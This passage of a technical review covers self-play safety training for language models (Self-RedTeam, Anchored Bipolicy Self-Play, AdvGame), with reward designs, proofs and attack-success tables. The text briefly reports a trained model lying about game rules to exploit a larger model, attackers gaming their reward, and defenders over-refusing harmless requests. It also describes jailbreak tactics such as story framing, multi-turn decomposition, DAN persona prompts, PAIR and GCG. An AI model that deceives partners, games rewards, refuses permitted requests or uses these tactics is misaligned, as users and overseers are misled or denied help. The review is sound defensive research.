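The sum measures how well recent rounds went for the learner, γ gives older rounds less weight, and β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose β and γ are both 1 and the learner gives up some coins, so that Aₜ is −0.5 and Bₜ is +1. If the learner's past advantages add up to +2, the total is +1.5 and training encourages the generosity. If they add up to −2, the total is −2.5 and training discourages it. The learner therefore tends to reward its partner after good rounds and punish it after bad ones, so the partner gains by treating the learner well.

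The model trains against its current version and stored past versions. Training requires access to the other player's rewards, but using the finished model does not. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Match | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy against greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative against cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative against greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
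| Advantage Alignment against itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment against cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment against greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Models trained with Advantage Alignment earn much more playing each other than greedy players do playing each other. Against a greedy player, a model trained this way earns only 1.3 points less than a greedy player would. It also takes some advantage of players that always cooperate. These results are averages over eight training runs, and Piche and colleagues report that two of them converged to greedy play. When they tried the same settings on another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

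Without the added term (β set to zero), every run became greedy in all three games, even when training included stored past versions as opponents. Split No-Comm, a similar game without messages, required the stored opponents as well as the added term. The full method earned 111 points a round in that game, but removing the stored opponents reduced this to 83, about the same as greedy play.

### Training against frozen models

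Piche and colleagues also tested robustness by training new models against frozen ones. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 updates, the Qwen model began to win more than its partner, partly by lying about the rules. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 Nano showed a similar pattern.

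New learners trained against frozen Advantage Alignment models found no way to exploit them and learned to cooperate. This is direct evidence of robustness, and stronger than the results against ready-made greedy players. But the learners were trained only to maximise their own reward, so the test does not cover an opponent that would accept a loss to harm its partner.

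## Self-RedTeam: one language model as attacker and defender

In SPIRAL, one language model learned games by playing both sides. *Self-RedTeam* uses the same arrangement for jailbreaks, with one model writing an attack, answering it, and learning from both roles. Liu, Jiang and colleagues introduced it in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, posted in June 2025. They designed it to replace the usual sequence, in which developers collect attacks on a finished model and then train the model to resist them. They published a version with more models and tests at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

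### The game

Each round starts with a *seed*, a short request from a public dataset called WildJailbreak. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files. The other half are harmless requests that look similar, such as one for a program that reads public government files. A full round has four steps:

1. The model receives the seed, with instructions to act as the attacker. It reasons in private and then rewrites the request. A harmful seed should stay harmful but become harder to recognise, and a harmless one should stay harmless but look suspicious.
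2. The same model, now with the defender's instructions, receives only the rewritten request. It also reasons in private before it answers.
3. A separate model called WildGuard acts as the judge. It decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.
4. Training updates the model's weights using the rewards of both roles.

Half of the seeds go straight to the defender, so that it also practises on plain requests. The private reasoning lets the attacker plan a disguise without revealing it to the defender. The judge doesn't see this reasoning either, so the game doesn't penalise harmful content in the reasoning.

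The defender's reward has two parts. It gains h points for a harmless answer and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains f points for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses f for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the negative of the total, which makes this part of the game zero-sum. If h and f are both 1, the main cases are:

| Request | Answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
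|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless and not a refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The harmless seeds are meant to prevent over-refusal. If every request were harmful, a defender that refused everything would earn the maximum of 2 points each time. When half the requests are harmless, that defender averages 1 point, while one that can tell the two kinds apart still earns 2. The attacker also scores higher when the defender refuses a harmless request, so training pushes it to find such requests.

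Two smaller rewards are not zero-sum. Both roles earn one for following the required format, and the attacker earns another for staying faithful to the seed. Liu and colleagues also measured each role's rewards against that role's average, much as SPIRAL did for each seat, and found this particularly important for good results.

Training on the game alone made the models worse at ordinary conversation. The main version of Self-RedTeam therefore adds fine-tuning on 30,000 ordinary prompts paired with the starting model's own answers. In all versions of the method, the model plays only against its current self, not against saved earlier copies.

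### Theorem 1 and its proof

Liu and colleagues motivate this design with a theorem about a simplified game. The attacker sends a prompt y, the defender answers, and the judge gives the pair a reward r between −1 and 1. An unsafe answer earns −1, a safe answer earns at least 0, and a refusal counts as safe. The defender tries to maximise r and the attacker tries to minimise it. According to *Theorem 1*, if the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every possible prompt.

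The proof compares the equilibrium with two simple alternatives:

1. A defender that refuses everything earns at least 0, whatever the attacker sends.
2. At equilibrium, the defender can't gain by switching to that policy. It must therefore already earn at least 0 on average against the equilibrium attacker.
3. The attacker can't gain by switching either, and one of its options is to send the same prompt y every time. No single prompt can therefore push the defender's expected reward below its equilibrium level, which is at least 0.

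If π_A and π_D are the equilibrium policies of attacker and defender, then for every prompt y,

E[r(y, π_D(y))] ≥ V(π_A, π_D) ≥ 0,

where V is the defender's expected reward.

Liu and colleagues finish their proof by assuming that the defender always gives the same answer to y. That answer must be safe, because an unsafe one would earn −1. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, and step 3 limits only the average reward of a random answer. Suppose the defender answers some prompt unsafely 10% of the time, earning −1, and safely 90% of the time, earning +0.2. Its average reward is −0.1 + 0.18 = +0.08, which satisfies the bound.

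This can happen only on prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends. If the attacker did send such a prompt, the defender could get a higher reward by always giving the safe answer, so the two policies would not be an equilibrium. But an attacker that can hold the defender to 0 with other prompts has no reason to send one that gives the defender +0.08. The defender then has no incentive to fix its answers to that prompt, even though a real user might send it. Liu and colleagues ran their safety tests at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word, so their results do not show how often a randomly sampled answer would be unsafe.

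The rewards used in training, where a refusal earns h + f or h − f instead of 0, would close this gap. A defender that refuses every harmful request and gives a harmless answer to every other request earns h + f on every prompt, the highest reward available. The game value is therefore h + f, and an equilibrium defender must average at least that much on each prompt. This is possible only if the judge gives every one of its answers the best possible rating.

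### What the theorem assumes

The theorem describes equilibrium but, as Liu and colleagues point out, does not guarantee that training reaches it. The guarantees for no-regret learners do not apply because Self-RedTeam keeps only the latest weights. The result is weaker near equilibrium. If each player could still gain up to ε by switching strategies, the defender's expected reward on some prompts could be as low as −2ε. With ε = 0.05 and safe answers worth 0, the defender could answer some prompts unsafely 10% of the time.

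Step 3 also requires an attacker that can send any prompt, but Self-RedTeam's attacker has to start from a seed, stay faithful to it, and fit the attack into one message. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat such requirements as limits on which policies the players may use, so the theorem then covers only attacks within those limits.

They also exclude defenders that refuse harmless requests, and claim that the theorem still applies unchanged. But the proof needs a small repair, because its first step relies on a defender that refuses everything. A defender that refuses only harmful requests and answers the others harmlessly could replace that defender.

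Finally, "safe" in the theorem means safe according to the judge. If WildGuard labels a harmful answer safe, an equilibrium defender can give that answer every time. A defender that refuses everything also satisfies the theorem as Liu and colleagues state it. The next section discusses this objection.

### Training only the attacker

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender. They took about 250 attacks from this attacker and from the self-play attacker, and had GPT-4o classify them using a published list of 35 jailbreak tactics.

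| Measure | Fixed defender | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks using the most common tactic | 86.3% | 29.8% |
| Entropy of the tactics, in bits | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |

Entropy is higher when attacks spread more evenly over more tactics. The effective number of tactics is 2 to the power of the entropy, which is the number of equally common tactics that would give the same entropy.

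Against the fixed defender, the attacker nearly always put the request inside a detailed story or setting. A best response can be this repetitive, like always playing paper against the player who favoured rock. A developer who used this attacker to look for weaknesses would mostly keep finding the same one.

The self-play attacker was more varied, but it still relied mainly on three tactics. It played down the request in 29.8% of attacks, added a setting in 27.6%, and implied the harm without stating it in 24.4%. The difference between the two attackers was smaller for harmless seeds, where the effective number of tactics was about 3.3 against the fixed defender and 4.9 in self-play.

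Late in training, only about half of the rewrites from the attacker trained alone were also faithful to their seeds. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the attacker exploiting the reward. Half of the seeds were harmless, so an attacker that turned every seed into a harmful request would be faithful to about half of them.

Liu and colleagues also cite *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, as evidence that self-play finds new attacks. The starting model's perplexity was 24.7 on attacks from self-play with the added fine-tuning, compared with 8.6 on its own attacks. This difference shows that training changed the attacks, but it doesn't show that self-play changed them more than training against a fixed defender would have. Odd wording also raises perplexity. For example, one seed question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia was rewritten to ask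 which "cryptic prophecy" had triggered the civil war.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found evidence, in a different system, against an obvious explanation for the greater variety, which is that a learning defender blocks whatever has just worked and so forces the attacker to try something else. Attacks that resembled a recently successful one succeeded more often than other attacks, by 13.3 percentage points when the defender was also learning and 13.5 points when it was frozen. Updating the defender did not measurably reduce this advantage, and the results rule out a reduction of more than about 3 points.

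### Training only the defender

In the opposite control, Liu and colleagues trained only the defender, on a fixed set of requests. It soon gave harmless answers almost every time and scored higher on refusals in training than the self-play defender. But it did worse on most tests outside training, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the fixed set.

The self-play defender's rate of harmless answers in training also settled near 100%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training was approaching the safe behaviour the theorem describes. But many attacks from outside training still succeeded, so the high rate mainly shows that the defender could resist its own attacker.

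The control was also a rather weak comparison. In Self-RedTeam, only the attacker disguises requests, and the control had no attacker, so its defender apparently trained on plain seeds alone. The self-play defender therefore had two advantages: it practised on disguised requests, and its opponent kept learning. Training a defender on rewrites from a frozen attacker would separate their effects. *GPT-Red* (2026), discussed below, includes a comparison with frozen attackers.

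### Results on benchmark attacks

The largest model that Liu and colleagues trained was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before training, disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak succeeded against it 74.2% of the time. The rate fell to 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and to 37.2% after self-play, both with the added fine-tuning. Self-play was clearly better on this test, but training on fixed attacks achieved nearly two thirds of its improvement, and more than a third of the attacks still succeeded after self-play.

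Self-play had no such benefit on DAN, a set of prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona without rules. Attacks on the two trained models succeeded 10.4% and 10.6% of the time.

The other four models show a similar pattern. Each pair in the table gives the attack success rate after training on fixed attacks, then the rate after self-play, again with the added fine-tuning.

| Starting model | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | DAN |
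|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% / 53.9% | 30.0% / 24.5% | 19.3% / 17.8% | 32.8% / 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% / 48.9% | 20.2% / 17.9% | 15.9% / 16.1% | 21.4% / 22.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% / 21.4% | 10.2% / 9.4% | 13.7% / 14.4% | 23.0% / 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 43.2% / 24.0% | 25.1% / 13.8% | 26.0% / 22.1% | 45.2% / 39.6% |

The model in the last row is a modified Llama that no longer refuses harmful requests, so it had the most room to improve. It was the only one for which self-play was clearly better on all four tests. For the other three models, the benefit was largest on WildJailbreak and small or absent on HarmBench and DAN. The advantage of self-play was most consistent on WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, the tests most closely related to its training. WildJailbreak supplied the training seeds, although the test uses a separate part of the dataset with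 disguised requests, and WildGuardTest comes from the same project as the judge.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. For the modified Llama, the WildJailbreak rate of 24.0% is an average over eight trained models, with a spread of about 8 points either way.

Without the added fine-tuning, self-play had a broader advantage. On HarmBench, it beat training on fixed attacks for all four models in the table, and for Qwen2.5-7B it lowered the attack success rate on DAN from 12.4% to 5.8%. But this version of Qwen2.5-7B was much worse at following ordinary instructions. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where another language model compares its answers with those of a strong reference model, fell from 33% to 21%. The added fine-tuning raised the score to 35%, but it also raised the attack success rate from 31.8% to 48.9% on WildJailbreak and from 5.8% to 22.2% on DAN.

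Liu and colleagues report in their abstract that Self-RedTeam improves safety by up to 95%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a reduction of that size on plain harmful requests from WildGuardTest, where the success rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Training on fixed attacks also lowered the rate to 0.3%.

### Over-refusal and hidden reasoning

A defender can also lower the success rate of attacks by refusing more often. For the modified Llama, self-play with the added fine-tuning reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from the control's 43.2% to 24.0%. But the share of harmless requests resembling attacks that the model answered also fell, from 89.4% to 80.6%. For the other models in the table, this share fell by only about half a percentage point to two points.

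The effect of private reasoning depended on the model. Liu and colleagues trained versions without it, and without the added fine-tuning. Without private reasoning, only 6.2% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the modified Llama, but it answered only 47.0% of the harmless lookalikes. With private reasoning, it answered 91.8% of the lookalikes, but 53.6% of the attacks succeeded. Qwen2.5-7B's over-refusal hardly changed, as it answered 95.2% of the lookalikes without private reasoning and 94.0% with it. Liu and colleagues conclude that private reasoning matters most for Llama models, though it also made the modified Llama much less robust.

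### Attackers that respond to the defender

All the benchmarks above are fixed sets of attacks. The version of HarmBench used here, for example, contains 1,500 attacks that 15 methods generated in advance, many of them against other models. Low attack success rates on such sets can be misleading. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had lower rates with Circuit Breakers than with Self-RedTeam on both DAN (5.0% vs. 21.3%) and HarmBench (10.5% vs. 13.8%), but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacker broke Circuit Breakers in every case.

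Liu and colleagues also tested the defender against attackers that adapt to its answers. One of them, X-Teaming, breaks a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and spreads them over several messages. A language model plans the conversation and revises its prompts as the defender replies. Liu and colleagues generated ten plans for each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench and carried out each plan over three turns. X-Teaming's success rate was 76% before self-play training and 66% after.

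If each of the 50 requests counts once, the number of successes fell from 38 to 33, which could easily be chance. This weak result is not surprising, because Self-RedTeam's attacker can send only one message per round, so the defender never practised on requests spread over a conversation. *Peer Pressure* (2026) cites similar results from Wen and colleagues for another retrained model. The success rate of single-message attacks on that model fell from 36.5% to 2.3%, but the rate for attacks over several messages fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%.

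The tests with responsive attackers did not include the defender trained on fixed attacks, so we can't tell from them whether self-play gave more protection than training on fixed attacks would have. A harder test would be to freeze the trained defender and train a new attacker against it, as Gleave and colleagues did with simulated robots.

### Overfitting to the judge

If the defender learned to exploit WildGuard's mistakes, any benchmark scored by WildGuard, or by a classifier with similar weaknesses, would overstate the defender's safety.

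Liu and colleagues argue that this does not explain their gains, partly because the defender also improved on four benchmarks that they call label-based. But a prompt's label can only establish whether the request is harmful. According to the appendix, a classifier decides whether the answer is harmful or a refusal. Plain refusals are probably easier to recognise than subtle harm, so tests that mainly count refusals may carry less risk of this error, but they still depend on a classifier's judgement.

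The scoring could also miss harmful content that came later in an answer. The models could write up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), including their private reasoning, but the classifier received only the first 512 tokens of the answer.

The control provides some evidence that overfitting to the judge is not the whole explanation. Both defenders trained with WildGuard and almost always satisfied it in training, yet the self-play defender usually did better on the tests. Equal exploitation of the judge would not explain that difference. The self-play defender might still have learned to exploit more of the judge's errors, though, because its attacker keeps changing the requests. A more direct test would be to have people, or a judge of a different design, score the same answers.

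### Cost and shared weights

Self-RedTeam takes little compute to train. Without the added fine-tuning, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four Nvidia H200 processors took 2 hours 43 minutes, compared with 1 hour 51 minutes for the control with fixed attacks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the times were 2 hours 14 minutes and 1 hour 33 minutes. Self-play took 44 to 47% longer, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its using 50% more training examples. With the added fine-tuning, the two methods took almost the same time on Llama, and self-play took about 15% longer on Qwen. The extra examples, rather than self-play itself, may account for part of the improvement over the control.

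Using one model for both roles takes about as much memory as ordinary safety training. Liu and colleagues also wanted the model to find and correct its own blind spots rather than overfit to an outside opponent's attacks. But an attacker with the same weights can share those blind spots, as may have happened with KataGo's weakness to ring-shaped groups of stones.

Shared weights can also weaken the attacker. Liu and colleagues sampled thousands of the attacker's responses and found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to write 25.3% of the attacks, compared with 7.2% for the modified Llama and at most 0.11% for the Qwen models. They suggest that Llama's strong tendency to refuse carried over into the attacker's role. They describe the refusals as an extra safeguard against misuse of the trained attacker, and note that the Llama defenders still improved. But a defender learns nothing about a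 disguise that its attacker refuses to write. Other researchers train the attacker and defender as separate models to avoid such conflicts, according to the survey of related methods in *ACEA* (2026).

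## Separate attacker and defender models: AdvGame and Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play

Self-RedTeam uses one network both to write jailbreaks and to resist them. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) argue that the theorem behind this method allows a defender that refuses everything, and that sharing weights weakens the attacks. They propose giving each role its own small set of trainable weights. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, a project at Meta, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained two complete models, one for each role, in a system called AdvGame. They also tested what happens when the attacker stops learning, a comparison missing from the Self-RedTeam experiments.

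### Always refusing as an equilibrium

In the simplified game of Theorem 1, a refusal earns the defender 0 points and an unsafe answer earns −1. Suppose that for some malicious prompts, no safe answer earns more than 0. If the attacker sends only those prompts, the defender cannot do better than refuse them all. If the defender refuses everything, it earns 0 whatever the attacker sends, so the attacker cannot gain by sending other prompts. The two policies form a Nash equilibrium, even though a defender that refuses everything would be useless as a chatbot.

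La Malfa and colleagues compare this defender with an ideal "oracle" that handles malicious prompts safely and gives the most helpful safe answer to all others. An attacker facing the oracle also does best by sending only malicious prompts, so the oracle earns 0 too. The oracle is better only on prompts that the attacker never sends, so its advantage does not affect the game's value. Under the theorem's assumptions, reaching equilibrium therefore guarantees safety but not helpfulness.

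This argument is right about the theorem, but the rewards Liu and colleagues used in training rule out the always-refuse equilibrium. A refusal earns the defender less on a harmless request than on a harmful one, so an attacker facing a defender that always refuses would send harmless requests. The defender could then earn more by answering them.

Self-RedTeam training also only slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. In tests by La Malfa and colleagues, trained models of three sizes answered 89 to 97% of such requests in the XSTest benchmark, about 2 to 3 percentage points less than the original models.

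Training can still make a defender refuse much more often. Paulus and colleagues tested LifelongSA, an earlier method that alternates between training an attacker and a separate defender. WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests succeeded against its defender only 0.1% of the time, but the defender answered only 11.2% of the harmless requests that resemble them.

### Do shared weights weaken the attacker?

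The other objection concerns how training changes the shared weights θ. Let J(θ) be the defender's average reward when one model plays both roles, so that the attacker's average reward is −J(θ). La Malfa and colleagues calculate that when a small step improves the defender, the attacker's reward changes in proportion to the inner product of the gradients of the defender's and attacker's rewards. When the gradients point in similar directions, this product is positive, and they argue that improving the defender then also improves the attacker, so the model becomes consistent with itself instead of robust.

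The attacker's reward is exactly the negative of the defender's, so their gradients are always opposite. Adding them would give zero, and the model would learn nothing.

Self-RedTeam avoids this because it uses only part of each gradient. The defender's part changes how the model answers a given prompt, and the attacker's part changes which prompts it writes. La Malfa and colleagues give the combined update in another formula. If r is the defender's reward, the update is the average of

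r · ∇ log π(answer | prompt) − r · ∇ log π(prompt).

Let g_D be the average of the first term and g_A the average of the second, including its minus sign. The objection then depends on how these two parts interact. After a small step of size η along g_D + g_A, each role's gain against a frozen copy of the other is approximately

defender: η(|g_D|² + g_D · g_A)

attacker: η(|g_A|² + g_D · g_A).

The term g_D · g_A appears only when the two roles share weights. If it is negative, each role undoes part of what the other has learned, and if it is positive, they help each other. For example, if g_D and g_A both have length 1 and their inner product is −0.5, both roles improve half as fast as they would with separate weights. La Malfa and colleagues do not report measuring this product, so we cannot tell from their theory whether sharing weights does harm.

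Their two examples do not settle the question either. When the defender resists an attack, training makes the model less likely to write that attack again. They interpret this as the model avoiding prompts it already handles, but an attacker with its own weights would also abandon attacks that fail. When an attack succeeds, training makes the attack more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The model produces these two texts under different instructions, so a large enough network could plausibly learn both changes.

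Some evidence does suggest interference. The Llama model described in the previous section, which had a strong tendency to refuse, also refused to write a quarter of its attacks. Paulus and colleagues also argue that a model that writes harmful attacks when suitably prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. A user could get such attacks from the released model by giving it the attacker's instructions. With separate models, a developer can release the defender and keep the attacker private.

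### Two adapters on a frozen model

*Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play* (ABS), the method that La Malfa and colleagues propose, separates the roles without training two full models. It uses *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W + BA.

If W is a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, it contains 16 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 128,000. B and A form an *adapter*. ABS trains one adapter for the attacker and another for the defender, both on the same frozen model. Each adapter learns only from its own role's reward, so the term g_D · g_A disappears. The attacker still affects what the defender learns, but only through the prompts it sends.

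La Malfa and colleagues kept Self-RedTeam's seeds, instructions and judge, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. For the largest model, LoRA added about 2% more parameters, and training took five hours on three Nvidia H200 GPUs. Each cell below gives the attack success rates (%) for the original model, Self-RedTeam and ABS, in that order.

| Test | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
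| WildGuardTest, disguised requests | 28.2 / 23.4 / 12.2 | 27.9 / 17.8 / 16.9 | 14.6 / 11.6 / 13.1 |
| WildGuardTest, plain requests | 11.9 / 5.6 / 1.9 | 4.0 / 0.2 / 1.0 | 1.7 / 0.5 / 2.2 |
| WildJailbreak | 94.9 / 88.5 / 72.1 | 89.7 / 72.6 / 75.6 | 84.5 / 66.1 / 70.6 |
| DAN | 67.7 / 60.3 / 32.0 | 61.3 / 42.3 / 38.3 | 64.7 / 46.7 / 44.6 |
| HarmBench | 24.1 / 15.6 / 8.8 | 23.4 / 15.6 / 15.6 | 11.9 / 5.6 / 9.3 |

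ABS was clearly better at 3B, and the results at 7B were mixed. At 14B, Self-RedTeam did better on every test in the table except DAN. But ABS refused more of the harmful requests in a further test, StrongREJECT, at all three sizes.

Separating the two roles helped most at 3B, which may be because a larger network has more room to keep them apart. But ABS also trains small adapters instead of the full model, and this could explain the pattern too. At 3B, Self-RedTeam lowered the average score on five reasoning tests from 74.5% to 67.1%, while ABS scored 73.8%, so full training may have damaged the small model. Training one adapter for both roles would show how much of the benefit comes from separation, but La Malfa and colleagues did not include that control.

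The adapters were also unstable. One 7B run was usable after 50 training steps and had collapsed by step 100. The collapsed model complied with only 3.2% of XSTest's harmless requests, yet the scoring counted 98.4% of HarmBench attacks on it as successful. Collapsed models typically wrote long rows of exclamation marks, so the scoring probably misclassified nonsense as harmful help.

### Attackers against the other method's defenders

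La Malfa and colleagues also used cross-play, matching each method's attacker with the other method's defender on 100 harmful requests. GPT-5.4 judged whether the defender had given substantial harmful help. The ABS attackers succeeded 17% of the time at 3B and 18% at 7B, while the Self-RedTeam attackers succeeded 6% at both sizes.

With 100 requests, a rate of 17% has a standard error of √(0.17 × 0.83 / 100), or about 3.8 percentage points. For a rate of 6%, it is about 2.4 points. The difference of 11 points at 3B has a standard error of about 4.4 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 to 20 points. At 7B, the interval runs from about 3 to 21. The difference is probably real, but it could be small. These intervals do not account for variation between training runs.

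La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the Self-RedTeam defender is markedly more permissive, but a stronger ABS attacker could produce the same result. Against the original Qwen models, the ABS attackers succeeded 35% of the time at 3B and 24% at 7B, compared with 18% and 9% for the Self-RedTeam attackers. These gaps are larger than those in cross-play, so the difference between the attackers could account for the entire cross-play difference.

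At 3B, some of this difference arose because Self-RedTeam's attacker often failed at the basic task, writing advice on how to improve a prompt instead of writing the prompt, according to a review by GPT-5.4. The results fit the claim that shared weights weaken the attacker. They also show that a stronger attacker doesn't always train a better defender, since the 7B defenders did about equally well on the benchmarks.

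### A reward that does not pay for gibberish

AdvGame uses separate models for the attacker and defender and changes the attacker's reward. The defender should comply with harmless requests and *deflect* harmful ones by engaging with the user and offering safe related information. Under the judge's instructions, a plain refusal scores 3 to 5 out of 10 and a constructive deflection scores 8 to 10, so refusing everything is a poor strategy.

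Paulus and colleagues argue that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy. Gibberish is a bad deflection and a bad answer, so an attacker that receives the negative of the defender's score can win by making the defender produce it. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for the opposite kind of good answer, which is compliance with a harmful request or deflection of a harmless one. With invented scores for a harmful request, the rewards might be:

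| Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward if zero-sum | Attacker's reward in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive deflection | 9 | −9 | 1 |
| Harmful help | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the zero-sum reward, the attacker receives as much for gibberish as for harmful help, whereas AdvGame's reward gives it nothing for gibberish. Self-RedTeam is zero-sum, but the extent of this problem depends on its judge. The attacker receives less for gibberish than for harmful help if the judge classifies gibberish as harmless, but the full reward if the judge mistakes it for harm, as apparently happened when the collapsed ABS model was scored.

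The guarantees for no-regret learners don't carry over to a game that is not zero-sum, but Paulus and colleagues show that an idealised version of their game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Each player is penalised for moving away from its starting model, which prevents two policies from tying for best. The idealised defender also chooses its answer to each prompt separately, so its best answer doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt. It therefore gives its best answer even to prompts the attacker never sends, unlike the always-refuse defender.

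Two of the proof's assumptions don't hold in real training. The proof lets the defender's answer depend on the original seed, but the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt. The proof also treats the answer to each prompt as independent of the others. A real network can't learn its answers that way, so the attacks it trains on still matter.

### Comparing answers and averaging weights

Language models are better at choosing between two answers than at scoring one answer accurately, so AdvGame trains on comparisons. The attacker writes two versions of each seed, and the judge discards any that change the seed's meaning. The defender answers each remaining version twice, and the judge picks the better answer. The judge then compares the two versions, using the defender's better answer to each, and picks the version that served the attacker better.

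Both models learn with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). If y_w is the preferred text, y_l the rejected one and π_ref the starting model, the loss is

−log σ( β [ log π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) − log π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ] ).

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred text more than that of the rejected text, both relative to the starting model.

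AdvGame also keeps a running average of each model's weights. The averaged models generate the attacks and answers used for training, and the averaged defender is the final model. This resembles the averaging in the no-regret theorems, but without their guarantee. Averaging worked well with DPO but badly with GRPO, which scores several answers individually and reinforces those that beat the group's average. With GRPO, using averaged weights to generate training texts raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 14.9% to 33.6%.

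### Results against adaptive attacks

Paulus and colleagues tested their defenders with attacks that adapt to the model being tested. In PAIR, a language model revises its prompt after reading each answer. TAP does the same but explores several revisions at once and drops the weak ones. GCG uses gradients to search for a string of characters, often unreadable, that makes the model comply. The table gives the success rates of these attacks against Qwen2.5-7B.

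| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| AdvGame's own attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

AdvGame was far more robust than Self-RedTeam to attacks in ordinary language, but not to GCG. This is as expected, because its training penalizes the attacker for moving away from the starting model, which keeps its prompts close to readable text. Paulus and colleagues accept this limit because filters can catch unreadable prompts. PAIR and TAP did not train against this defender either, so 7.2% may be well below the success rate of AdvGame's worst-case attacker.

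The results for Llama-3.1-8B were more mixed. PAIR's success rate fell from 42.5% for the original model to 23.7% with Self-RedTeam and 9.1% with AdvGame. But DAN prompts succeeded more often against AdvGame (42.0%) than against Self-RedTeam (32.3%). Both methods also made the model refuse more of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The original answered 98.8% of them, compared with 72.8% for Self-RedTeam and 69.9% for AdvGame. Paulus and colleagues attribute AdvGame's low rate to a weaker attacker, which generated too few convincing examples of such prompts.

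### Freezing the attacker

Self-RedTeam has two possible benefits, practice on disguised requests and an opponent that keeps learning, which the evidence in the previous section could not separate. Paulus and colleagues tested the effect of the opponent's learning by training AdvGame's defender against a frozen attacker, which still rewrote every seed but never learned from the results. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B and includes two other changes to AdvGame for comparison.

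| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame, frozen attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame, no averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | – |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

The defender trained against a frozen attacker achieved 99% of AdvGame's improvement on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. Either dropping the averaged weights or replacing the comparisons with separate scores for each answer hurt the results much more than freezing the attacker did. On these benchmarks, most of AdvGame's improvement over the original model evidently came from varied practice, a good training signal and stable learning.

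A frozen language model is a fairly demanding fixed adversary. It can write a new disguise each time for each of a large collection of seeds, so the defender can't memorise a list of disguises. This resembles domain randomisation in the robot experiments, where a broad fixed mixture sometimes worked as well as trained adversaries.

The learning attacker may still have made a worthwhile difference. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded about twice as often against the defender trained with a frozen attacker, and a developer who has already blocked most attacks would care about the rest. All three benchmarks use stored attacks, so testing each defender against a new attacker trained to beat it might show a larger gap between them, or no gap at all.

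Chance could account for some of the difference. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained defenders with a similar method and repeated each run three times. Its main method's success rates had a standard deviation of 5.4 points on WildJailbreak and 5.8 on DAN. If AdvGame's runs vary as much, differences of 8.1 and 4.7 points between single runs would not be unusual.

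The comparison between Self-RedTeam and AdvGame therefore can't show how much separate models contribute. The closest match to Self-RedTeam is the GRPO version of AdvGame, which also learns from individual scores. It did only slightly better than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and DAN, but much better on WildJailbreak and against PAIR, whose attacks succeeded 15.0% of the time instead of 37.2%. But this version also uses a different reward and judge, and AdvGame trained for up to 48 hours on 16 H200 processors, while Self-RedTeam trained for a few hours on four.

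### Training in alternation

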